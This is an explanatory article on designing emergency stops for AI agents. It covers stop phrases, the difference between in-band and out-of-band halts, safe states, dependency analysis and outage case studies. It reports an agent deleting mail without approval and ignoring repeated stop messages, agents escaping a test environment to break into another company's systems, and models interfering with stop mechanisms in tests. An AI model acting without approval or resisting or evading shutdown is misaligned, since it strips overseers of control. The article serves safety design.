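# Emergency Stops for AI Agents That Work When Infrastructure Fails and People Panic

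## What an emergency halt channel is

An emergency halt channel is a way to stop a running AI agent that does not rely on the agent's cooperation. An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools, accounts and machines. It can send email, edit files, run programs, place orders and, in some installations, move equipment. The halt channel is the whole path from a person's decision to stop the agent to the moment its effects cease. It includes any button, the wire or network behind it, the program that receives the signal, and whatever finally blocks the agent's next action. Railways, factories and nuclear reactors have long had equivalents, but agents that can do damage within minutes are much newer. In a case from February 2026, someone sent an agent a stop command several times without stopping it.

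### The OpenClaw inbox incident

OpenClaw is an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. Krebs on Security (2026) observes that it is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran it on a Mac mini. It worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, and then she pointed it at her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to," but it began deleting mail in bulk.

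Yue posted screenshots, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed. At 6:00 PM she asked from her phone what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running terminal commands throughout, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces a later message in which she told the agent that she could not get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host."

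Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue blamed a process called compaction. A language model can work on only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold everything the agent handles, including the user's instructions, the mail and the output of every command. When the window fills up, the software replaces older material with a shorter version. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to the lossy compression of a JPEG image. Yue reported that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction to wait for approval was lost in the process. Before the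 incident, she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she was not sure she had found them all.

Compaction may explain why the deleting started, but not why the stop messages failed, because those were new. OpenClaw's code offers a more likely explanation. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change made just after the incident, shows how the program had handled stop messages until then. It compared each incoming chat message with a short list: the command "/stop" and the words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". On a match, the program aborted the run directly, whatever the model might have produced next. But the entire message had to equal a listed entry, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces, so a bare "stop" would have matched but "STOP OPENCLAW" and Yue's other two commands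 would not. That her messages failed for this reason is an inference from the code; her own explanation covers only the lost instruction.

The developers' fix fits the inference. They added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list and made the program ignore trailing punctuation. The release notes for version 2026.2.24-beta.1 (OpenClaw, 2026) also list "do not do that" as a trigger, so the list then covered every phrase Yue had typed. The list has kept changing since. "Wait" aborted a run in February, but the current list in OpenClaw's *FAQ* omits it and includes "halt".

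So a person with professional knowledge of AI safety, watching the harm happen with a phone in her hand, appears to have sent a stop command in wording the software did not recognize. A longer list of phrases makes that less likely, but someone will always type a phrase that is not on it. The approval rule and the stop messages also shared a weakness, because both were text that the agent's own software had to handle correctly. After the incident, the agent produced an apology and wrote the approval rule into its memory file, whose contents survive compaction. That makes the rule more durable, but it is still text for the model to follow. The episode ended through an action on the underlying computer, which did not require the agent to understand anything.

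### The parts of an agent that a stop can act on

A language model only produces text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own." An ordinary program called the harness runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions it requests. On each turn, the harness sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request, for example to run a particular command. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence for its own models, with the application executing the code.

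In Yue's case, one command searched the inbox and returned up to twenty messages. To delete any of them, the model had to make another request, the harness had to execute that request using the mail login Yue had given it, and the mail service had to move the messages. That final step is the effect boundary, the point where a requested action takes effect. For other agents, it might be a database commit, a payment or the movement of a valve. Before that boundary, "delete everything older than February 15" is only text, and the harness can prevent the deletion completely by never executing it. A stop can therefore act on any part of the route without changing the model's behavior, though each choice leaves something else running.

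| Part | Role | What a stop there achieves | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including requests to act | No new requests | Commands the harness has already started |
| Harness | Calls the model and executes its requests | No further request becomes an action | Background processes it launched earlier |
| Tools | Reach mail, files, browsers, payment services | One route to the outside world closes | Other tools that reach the same place |
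| Credentials | Prove to an account that the agent may act | The account refuses new actions | Local work, and accounts with other credentials |
| Host | Runs the harness | Everything on that machine ends | Jobs already handed to other machines |
| Network | Connects the host to the model and to services | Remote services receive nothing more | Local work and jobs already sent |
| Power | Supplies the host and any equipment | Host and equipment go dead | Anything running elsewhere |

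The last column is mostly actions already queued, delegated or sent when the stop order comes. How many there are depends on where the tools run. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the user's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's side. Killing a harness on a laptop prevents any further client tool from running, but it cannot end a search already under way on Anthropic's servers.

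In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes agents as combinations of models, tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users, and warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. Whoever stops an agent may not own it. Perez recounts that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut down the intrusion from its own side without knowing whose agents they were.

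### In-band and out-of-band stops

An in-band stop travels through the agent's own inputs or software, while an out-of-band stop bypasses them. Yue's phone messages were in-band, and her run to the Mac mini was out-of-band.

A typed request to stop can fail if it matches no stop phrase, because it then becomes ordinary input for the model. By default, according to OpenClaw's FAQ, such a message steers the run "at the next model boundary", meaning the next time the harness calls the model, so a command already executing continues. Two other settings hold messages until the current run has finished, which is too late to stop it.

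A message that does match works better, because the harness acts on it without going through the model. The typed abort is still in-band by the definition above, because the agent includes the harness, and the abort works only if the chat app delivers the message and the harness is responsive enough to recognise it. OpenClaw's documentation calls it "out-of-band", which is accurate only with respect to the model. For background processes that the agent has started, the FAQ advises asking the agent to run a kill command, which depends on the model as well.

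Lee, Kim and Park, in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested putting text in web pages to stop agents that read it. They call this an external kill switch, but it is still in-band because the text enters through the agent's inputs and works only if the model complies.

In-band stops are still worth having. OpenClaw's "/stop" aborts the current run, clears the follow-up messages queued for that session, and ends any sub-agents (agents the run has spawned), all with one command. Someone killing processes by name could easily miss a sub-agent. An in-band stop becomes a problem when it is the only stop available. An out-of-band route can fail too. Yue's depended on her being close enough to run to the machine, so she couldn't have used it from an airport.

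### Pausing, cancelling, killing and isolating

"Stop" covers at least four operations. Pausing holds an agent between steps with its state intact so that it can continue later. This suits a person who wants to look before deciding, but the agent's credentials stay valid, and anything that resumes the harness also resumes the task. Cancelling ends the current task but leaves the harness running and ready for the next instruction, as OpenClaw's "/stop" does. Killing makes the operating system end the process without waiting for the program to clean up, so a half-written file stays half-written. Isolating cuts off the process's access to its network, credentials or tools, but may leave it running. This preserves memory and logs for an investigation, but the agent can still damage anything it can reach.

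Existing products assign these operations to different keys, which are easy to confuse in a hurry. In Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, Esc cancels the current operation only if no dialog is open and no prompts are queued. If prompts are queued, Esc clears the queue and the operation continues. The documentation calls Ctrl+C "a hard stop". In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Ctrl+C cancels the current generation, but killing background agents takes a separate key combination, pressed twice within three seconds. Each arrangement makes sense for everyday work, where an accidental kill is a nuisance. In an emergency, though, a person may press the key they know, see the screen change, and wrongly conclude that the agent has stopped.

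### The industrial emergency stop

Machine builders settled on a simpler control, typically a large red button within the operator's reach. It is designed for a frightened user or a bystander who has never run the machine. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stop functions, specifies three properties for it that also apply to emergency stops for agents.

A single human action triggers the emergency stop, with no menu or confirmation. The person need not know what the machine is doing, only that it should stop. The stop overrides every other function in every operating mode, so a machine halfway through an automatic cycle stops without finishing it. The machine may still need power to brake, and machinery standards sort stops into categories on that basis. The stop latches, meaning it stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. Resetting it does not restart the machine,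 which requires a separate action.

Yue's controls look poor by comparison. She sent three commands, crossed a room or more, and then had to find and kill several processes. Her messages had no priority over the task in progress unless they matched the list. Her controls also didn't latch. After a run is cancelled, OpenClaw is ready to begin another at the next message, and killing a process does not by itself prevent a person or scheduled job from launching it again.

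Engineers treat a machine's emergency stop as a backup to its guards and interlocks, which work without anyone noticing a problem. The stop is useless until a person has recognised the danger and acted. Yue's approval rule was meant to be the guard, but it was already gone when she tried to use the stop.

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Perez objects that such requirements rarely specify who may press the button, when they may press it, or what a safe state is. The analogy with machinery is weakest on the last point. A circular saw can hurt almost nobody once its blade stops, but an agent halted halfway through moving a company's customer records from one database to another may leave people relying on two incorrect copies.

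## Choosing the safe state and the time allowed to reach it

The safe state is the condition in which the agent, and whatever it operates, can remain without further harm. The designer should define it before choosing a stop mechanism, because the choice of mechanism can otherwise determine it by accident. For example, a designer who starts with a power switch makes "everything off" the safe state by default, whether or not it is safe.

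Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that defines a safe state or sets the order in which a shutdown should proceed. The nearest thing to a rule on what to preserve is a Chinese requirement that providers store the relevant records when they suspend a service over a major security threat.

### Writing the safe state down

A useful description is concrete enough for a stranger to check. For an agent halted halfway through moving customer records to a new database, it might read as follows (the details are invented):

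- Only two named administrators can write to either database.
- Staff and customers use the old database, and the new one is offline.
- Each batch of records is either complete in the new database or absent from it.
- The log of completed batches sits where the agent cannot change it.
- The business can run like this for 48 hours.

The list does not mention the agent's process, so a process that is still running meets it if it cannot write anywhere. Killing the process is not enough if the new database stays online. The halt channel therefore has to remove write access and control which database people see, and killing the harness does neither.

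A safe state needs a time limit because it can stop being safe. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes alone could not hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. The locomotive caught fire that night. Firefighters cut its fuel and, as railway instructions directed, switched off its electrical breakers. As Perez recounts, the air pressure then leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

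Just after the fire, the train was stationary with its engine off, and it looked safe. The description of a safe state therefore has to name whatever keeps that state in place. Agents create similar dependencies. If an agent renews a temporary firewall block every hour, the block lapses within an hour of the agent being halted, when everyone believes the emergency is over.

### Stop categories for machines and agents

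IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Category 0 immediately cuts power to the moving parts. The motor maker JVL, following the standard, calls this an uncontrolled stop. Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards.

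A category 0 stop may not be the safest, because a heavy machine without power may coast. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the machine's zone until it has finished coasting. In a category 1 stop, the motors do the braking. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for the IRC5 robot controller, describes motors that stop the robot and lose power after about one second. In a category 2 stop, the robot keeps to its path as it slows and its drives stay powered, according to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. wenglor's *Stop Category* permits categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but not category 2, which it reserves for changes of operating mode.

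For an agent, a category 0 stop means killing it immediately. This suits cases where every further action does damage and a half-finished one is easy to repair, such as an agent deleting mail. Work already in progress is the equivalent of a machine coasting after its power is cut, and ordinary cancel functions may leave much of it running. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. When a tool ran in a worker thread, a line of execution separate from the main program, it could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Killing the whole process ends such threads too, but it cannot recall a request that has already left the machine.

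The category 1 equivalent is to finish the current transaction and then kill the agent. A transaction is a group of changes that should take effect together or not at all, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. The program that stops the agent must identify which actions have passed their commit point. Khan places this point where the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself, for example when it hands an email over for delivery. The harness or the database should finish the transaction, because a model asked to wrap up its work might do more than that. The stop also needs a deadline that the agent cannot extend, like the robot's one second, because a stuck transaction would otherwise delay the stop indefinitely.

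Category 2 corresponds to a pause that leaves the agent's memory, credentials and database locks intact. Existing software often pauses less than it appears to. Five of Khan's six frameworks can pause for human approval before an action, but in all five, a parallel branch of the work could still act while one branch was paused. When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear. Khan fixed it by making every effect pass through a separate program, which added about a millisecond per write. The fix works only if no effect can bypass that program.

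An agent and its equipment may need different stop categories, in which case a button that does the same thing to both will be wrong for one of them. For example, if an agent adjusts a building's ventilation, an operator can kill the agent at once while the fans keep turning at their last approved speed.

### Why a process plant shuts down in order

A refinery or chemical reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in mid-reaction. Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve without regard to that condition can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. For example, if one switch stops both the feed and the coolant pump of a reactor that generates heat, the material already inside keeps reacting and heating the vessel without cooling. The operators need to stop the feed first, keep the coolant moving until the temperature falls, and then stop the pump.

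Engineers plan such sequences in advance and build much of the response into equipment. Sensors detect when a measurement crosses a threshold, and a separate logic system closes valves to bring the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide backup if that system fails. Operators have written procedures because few people could work out the right order at three in the morning with alarms sounding.

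The order of shutdown steps matters for agents, as it does for a hot reactor. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping an agent can trigger further activity. This might happen if a supervisor program restarts anything that crashes. If operators kill the agent before the supervisor, a new copy starts seconds later. A sub-agent might also treat its parent's silence as a fault and take over the parent's task.

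A sensible shutdown sequence first refuses new payments, writes or commands at the effect boundary. It then stops whatever launches or restarts agents, then the agents themselves, and then deals with the queue. Logging and monitoring stop last, because people need them to see whether the earlier steps worked. This way, most of the harm ends at the first step even if a later one fails. However, *Safe AI Evaluation* acknowledges that a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated work when records of who started which task are incomplete.

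### The Cruise robotaxi

A system can also do harm by leaving a safe state to try to reach a better one. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. Cruise (2024) filed a commissioned report on the crash with California's utilities regulator, including a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi hit the pedestrian at about 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her, and stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

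Cruise had designed two main responses to a collision, pulling over out of traffic or remaining stationary. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between them using factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. Exponent reported that the laser sensors the collision software relied on had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view just before impact, and that the software classified a frontal collision as a side one. The car therefore began to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, where it should have stopped, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it kept moving. It stopped when the software registered a fault because one wheel was no longer turning in step with the others.

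Cruise had reason to make the car pull over, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash and the company had faced heavy criticism over stranded cars blocking streets. The industry calls the intended end state a "minimal risk condition." Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this means only a stable stopped condition, whose risk need not be minimal. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote assistance. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. Cruise's software fix would have kept it stationary.

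Trains also sometimes keep moving after an alarm. On modern British carriages, pulling the alarm between stations does not apply the brakes, so the driver can choose to stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely. The robotaxi made the comparable decision on its own, based on an incorrect assessment of what had just happened.

For software agents, the nearest equivalent of the pullover is automatic clean-up. A program that reverses an agent's last hour of payments takes new consequential actions, and it depends on someone having correctly identified the bad payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects when necessary. The Cruise case is a reason to make that a separate step, taken after a person has looked at what happened.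 Discarding an uncommitted database transaction is a safe exception, because none of its changes have taken effect.

### The time budget

Once the safe state is on paper, the designer can estimate how much harm will occur on the way to it:

**harm = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to reach the control + time to take effect) + work in flight**

The result is a count of harmful actions, which the designer can multiply by the harm each one causes. Detection ends when someone understands that something is wrong, which may be well after the first alarm. In 2014, staff at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, saw high-pressure alarms but attributed them to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The cause was a toxic chemical, whose release killed four workers.

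In this invented example, an agent starts sending wrong payments at 120 a minute. When the stop takes effect, another 40 are already in the bank's queue and will go through. Staff need three minutes to notice the problem, two to decide, and one to reach the control. The table compares three arrangements. In the first, the agent uses a credential that lasts five minutes, and staff stop it by refusing to renew the credential.

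| Arrangement | Payments per minute | Human time | Time to take effect | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential expires | 120 | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 1,360 |
| Local kill | 120 | 6 minutes | 2 seconds | about 764 |
| Local kill and a rate cap | 10 | 6 minutes | 2 seconds | about 100 |

The credential figure assumes the worst case, in which the agent renewed its credential just before the order to stop. Using a local kill instead of waiting for the credential to expire prevents about 600 wrong payments. Making the kill instantaneous would prevent only four more, because 720 of the remaining 764 go out during the six minutes of human time. A faster switch helps little when human time makes up most of the delay. At the trading firm Knight Capital, people took about 45 minutes to halt faulty software in 2012.

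Noticing the problem a minute sooner would prevent 120 payments. Without a cap, an automatic trip that fired 30 seconds after the fault began would limit the total to about 104 payments, but it would also produce false alarms. The cap is simpler but slows legitimate work to a twelfth of its normal speed, so a business might apply it only to new payees or to payments above a certain size.

The cap is also less effective if people notice faults by counting them. In the example, 360 wrong payments go out before anyone reacts. If staff react because that many complaints or error messages have piled up, a capped agent takes 36 minutes to reach that number, and the total comes to about 430. That is better than 764 but far worse than 100, so a rate cap needs a detector that can recognise a small number of bad actions.

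A designer can also work backwards from the acceptable loss to the time allowed. If the business can absorb 200 wrong payments, the 40 in the queue leave room for 160, which the agent sends in 80 seconds. A person takes six minutes to respond, so no manual switch can meet that limit. The designer can either automate the stop or cap the rate at about 26 payments a minute. This calculation assumes a steady rate, so an agent that can launch copies of itself also needs a limit on the number of copies.

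Another approach is to delay an action's effect. Perez proposes that the law should require an interval before some actions become irreversible, such as holding a transfer before settlement or keeping a deletion recoverable. In the example, a ten-minute hold would last longer than the whole response, so staff could recover every wrong payment, provided the stop also froze the release of held payments. A one-minute hold would let them recover far fewer. Perez would limit these holds to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

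### Safe states and manual fallback in three sectors

A safe state is tolerable only while people can get by without the agent. The table gives illustrative starting points for three kinds of agent, but a real installation would need its own analysis.

| | Finance: agent that sends payments | Healthcare: agent that drafts drug orders | Industrial plant: agent that adjusts settings |
|---|---|---|---|
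| Safe state | No new payments; a list shows each recent one as settled, recallable or unknown | Clinician-approved orders stay in force; unreviewed ones wait for a clinician | Ordinary controllers hold the last settings that operators approved, or operators shut the plant down in order |
| Stop for the agent | Finish the current payment within a few seconds, then kill | Kill at once | Kill at once |
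| What must keep running | Account monitoring and staff logins | Patient records, pumps and alarms | Cooling, alarms and the automatic shutdown system |
| Manual fallback | Staff with a separate way to pay, and a list of payments that cannot wait | Printed medication lists and clinicians who write orders by hand | Operators who practise without the agent, and gauges and valves they can reach |

Trading agents need a different safe state from payment agents. Cancelling a trading agent's open orders leaves the firm with whatever the agent has already bought, and the value of those holdings keeps changing. Selling everything automatically could itself do harm. A better safe state has no open orders, a known list of holdings, and a named trader responsible for them.

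In a hospital, holding an agent's orders for review can stop a dangerous dose, but it can also delay an antibiotic that a patient needs within the hour. The fallback therefore needs enough clinicians to review the held orders, most urgent first, and a list they can read with the agent's own software switched off. In a plant, the weak point may be the operators' lack of practice. After watching an agent make every adjustment for two years, they may no longer be quick at making adjustments themselves, even though the valves still work.

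Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should be legally required to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Existing US continuity rules for these sectors cover emergency operation and recovery, but none requires providers to be able to deliver the service without AI.

The interruption may come from outside the organisation and last longer than planned. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access to Fable 5 returned only on 1 July. A business that depended on either model would have needed a safe state that lasted longer than 48 hours. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) urges organisations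 to plan for such shutdowns, as members of Congress propose laws that would make them easier to order.

Fallback capacity is usually small. If four clerks can each check and send 30 payments an hour, together they send two a minute, while the agent sends 120 a minute. Someone has to decide beforehand which one in 60 payments the clerks will send, and wages probably come first. Without that decision, the person at the stop control knows that pressing it may also stop the payroll.

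## Judging whether a halt channel is independent of the agent

A halt channel is independent of an agent if no single fault and no action by the agent can disable the channel while the agent keeps working. Few channels meet that definition completely, but a designer can find out how far one falls short by listing everything it depends on. Oil refineries follow a strict version of the rule by keeping the emergency shutdown system separate from the controllers that run the plant day to day. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s, relied on the same software to deliver the treatment and to keep it safe.

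### The dependency list

The procedure starts with a single stop order. The designer follows it from the person's hand to the effect boundary and notes what it needs under eight headings:

- Host: the computer that receives the order and acts on it.
- Operating system: the software on that computer that starts and ends programs.
- Network: every link the order crosses, including a mobile connection.
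- Name lookup: the service, usually the Domain Name System (DNS), that turns a name such as a web address into the numerical address computers use.
- Identity service: whatever checks that the person may give the order.
- Cloud provider: any outside company whose machines handle the order.
- Power: the supply at both ends and in between.
- Staff access: a person who is awake, knows what to do, and can get into the building or the account.

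Each item then gets one of four marks. An item is "not needed" if the halt order does not need it, "separate" if the order needs it but the agent does not use it, "shared" if the order needs it and the agent also uses it, and "exposed" if the agent can change it.

Through any shared or exposed item, one fault can disable both the agent's ordinary controls and the emergency stop. This is a problem unless losing the item also ends everything the agent is doing. If a laptop's battery dies, the stop button on its screen stops working, but so does any agent that runs entirely on that laptop. Few agents run that way. If the agent runs in a data centre, a power cut at the office may disable the stop control and leave the agent running. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after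 they lost their grid connection.

The items on the list depend on other things, some of which are hard to guess. PlanetScale, a company that hosts databases, lost part of its management system in October 2025 when Amazon's cloud service had a major outage. According to sysdesign-wiki's *PlanetScale — Report on our investigation of the 2025-10-20 incident in AWS us-east-1* (2025), the management system relied on a program that distributes passwords and keys. That program relied on Amazon's file storage, which relied on Amazon's service for temporary logins, which relied on an Amazon database. A name-lookup error made the database unreachable, and everything that depended on it failed. A designer who had listed only "cloud provider: Amazon" would have been right, but would not have known how many separate faults at Amazon could disable the system.

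Some models have interfered with stop mechanisms in tests, so a halt channel must not depend on anything the agent can change or on the services the agent relies on. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. A designer cannot settle that, but can look up what the agent's account has permission to change and mark all of it as exposed, even if the agent has no reason to touch it. If the account can grant itself more permissions, anything those would let it change is also exposed.

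### A stop command sent by phone

Suppose an agent runs on an office computer, under an administrator account, and takes its orders through a chat app, as Yue's did. The operator is out of the office and types "/stop" on a phone.

| Item | What the command needs | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The agent's own computer, with the harness running and free to respond | Exposed |
| Operating system | The same computer's system, which an administrator can reconfigure | Exposed |
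| Network | A mobile connection for the phone, and the office line that the agent also uses | Shared |
| Name lookup | A way for the office computer to find the chat company's servers | Shared |
| Identity service | The phone's login to the chat app, and the harness's login, stored on the agent's computer | Exposed |
| Cloud provider | The chat company's servers, which also carry the agent's ordinary orders | Shared |
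| Power | The office supply and the phone's battery | Shared, but harmless if all the agent's work ends with the office supply |
| Staff access | Someone with the phone, a signal and the right account | Separate |

Almost everything between the phone and the agent's next action is part of the agent's own environment, though the phone feels independent because it is a different object in a different place. Only staff access is separate, and it stops being separate if the agent sorts the messages that would have alerted the operator.

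The list can also be used to evaluate changes. For example, the command could go instead to a second computer that the agent can't access and that can disconnect the agent's computer from the network. The stop would then no longer share a host or operating system with the agent, and the agent couldn't access the login that receives the command. This stop is out-of-band, but it still needs the office line, name lookup and the chat company, so a fault in any of those would defeat it, as it would the original command. If the operator could dial the second computer directly over a mobile connection, those three would drop off the list of shared items as well.

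A designer with more than one halt channel should compare the channels with each other in the same way. Yue's run to the computer didn't depend on a network, name lookup or chat company, so it would have worked despite faults that blocked her phone. But both routes needed the computer to respond, so she would have lost both if it had frozen while the agent's requests were still going through.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

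A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several channels at once. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, quantifies this risk with the beta factor, β. For two channels, β is the fraction of one channel's failures that would also disable the other.

Suppose each channel fails 1 time in 100 when someone uses it. This is its probability of failure on demand, p. If the two channels' failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If they share some failures, the chance is:

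**P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

Here βp is the chance that a shared fault disables both channels, and the squared term is the chance that each channel has a separate fault at the same time. If 10% of failures are shared, then in a million emergencies shared faults disable both channels 1,000 times and separate faults do so 81 times. The total of 1,081 is about 1 in 925, more than ten times the rate for unrelated channels. If 1% are shared, both channels fail in about 1 emergency in 5,000.

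| Failures shared (β) | Two channels both fail | Three similar channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 925 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A third channel of the same kind protects only against the coincidences. With 10% of failures shared, it cuts the 81 coincidences to about 1 but leaves the 1,000 shared faults unchanged. The table assumes that a shared fault disables all three channels, which is somewhat pessimistic. If half of the shared faults left the third channel working, all three would still fail about 1 time in 2,000, far more often than one in a million.

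A third channel that shares nothing with the other two helps far more. All three fail only if it also fails during one of those 1,081 emergencies. If it fails 1 time in 100, that happens about 11 times in a million, or roughly 1 in 92,500. So someone who already has two software stops on the agent's computer gains little from adding another there, but a great deal from adding a switch that works without the computer.

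IEC 61508 estimates β from a checklist of protective measures, and its values for sensors and valves run from 1% to 10%. ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, uses a checklist that gives points for measures such as physical separation and different designs, and it requires controls with two channels to score at least 65 out of 100. Both checklists draw on long experience with hardware, but designers of halt channels for agents have no comparable record. They can use the formula to compare two designs, but should be wary of quoting its output as a failure rate. The value of p also changes between tests, because hidden faults build up in a channel.

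The formula also assumes that emergencies happen at random moments. A runaway agent that has used up its computer's memory is more likely to need stopping and harder to stop through that computer, so p may be much higher than 1 in 100 during an emergency. β also doesn't cover an agent that acts against its own stop, because that is not a random fault. The designer has to address that risk by going back to the items marked "exposed" and removing the agent's access to them.

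### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to check spare network capacity disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that its tool for blocking such mistakes had failed because of a bug.

The loss of the network then broke name lookup. Facebook's DNS servers were still running, but each was set to stop advertising its location to the internet if it could not reach a data centre. This rule makes sense when one site has a fault, because traffic then goes to a healthy one. This time every site had lost its connection, so all the DNS servers stopped advertising and nobody could find Facebook's servers.

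Losing name lookup also broke many of the internal tools engineers used for repairs. Facebook's out-of-band network for reaching its equipment was down as well, and the company did not explain why. Because a network labelled as the alternative failed in the same incident as the main one, an assessor should trace a halt channel's path rather than rely on its name.

Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but security measures slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even with physical access. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees lost email and internal messaging and could not get into their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Facebook judged the extra security worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may be right for a social network, where the outage itself was the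 harm. But a runaway agent can do more harm the longer staff wait outside a locked door, so the staff-access entry should include how the door opens when the network is down.

### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, lost its mobile, home internet and business services on 8 July 2022. The outage lasted about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the Canadian regulator commissioned, traces the outage to 4:43 a.m., when staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the routers at the centre of the network. The excess data overloaded those routers, and they began to fail within two minutes.

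Rogers had redundant routes between its sites, and Xona Partners considered the network well designed overall. But its central routers all lacked the same overload protection, so having more of them did not help. This is a national-scale example of the third-channel problem from the table.

The network that engineers used to manage the equipment ran over the same central routers. Remote staff could not get in, and neither the operations centre nor other important sites had a backup link from another company, so Rogers had to send people to the equipment. Staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, so the incident team struggled to assemble or talk. Rogers took close to five hours to send SIM cards from competing networks to its remote sites. Without the error logs from the failed routers, engineers could not identify the cause for about 14 hours, and they spent part of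 that time pursuing the wrong one. In terms of the dependency list, one fault disabled the service, the repair channel, the evidence and the means of calling for help.

The failure also kept many customers' phones from switching to another company's network for emergency calls. Rogers's radio masts stayed on the air while the network behind them was down, so the phones remained connected to Rogers. A halt channel can also appear to work when it doesn't. If the phone app shows "connected" because it can reach the chat company, the operator still doesn't know whether the stop order reached the agent. A backup channel that starts only when the main one appears dead may never start.

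Rogers has since built a physically separate management network, bought backup links from other companies for critical sites, and given its incident teams phones on rival networks. The regulator's file on the outage, the CRTC's *General Information*, includes a July 2026 letter in which Rogers says it had already confirmed carrying out every measure Xona Partners recommended.

### Outages in 2026 that disabled controls or warnings

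At Facebook and Rogers, the service and its repair tools went down together. For someone trying to stop an agent, it is worse when only the controls fail. Cloud companies often separate the control plane, which customers use to start, stop and configure things, from the data plane, which does the customers' work. This lets customers' services keep running when the controls fail. Cloudflare, for example, said the separation helped limit the damage when its own dashboard failed. But if the service is a misbehaving agent and the stop runs through the control plane, such a failure disables the stop and leaves the agent running.

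That combination occurred at the hosting company Fly.io on 6 January 2026. According to its status updates, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Fly.io* (2026), running machines were expected to stay up, but nobody could log in to the dashboard or create, start or stop a machine. An agent on one of those machines could have kept running while its owner was unable to log in and stop it. In March, a similar problem affected Kong, which provides gateways that pass or block requests between programs. According to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), a partial repair let gateways download their existing configuration, but customers still could not change it, so anyone planning to stop an agent by adding a rule to its gateway would have had to wait.

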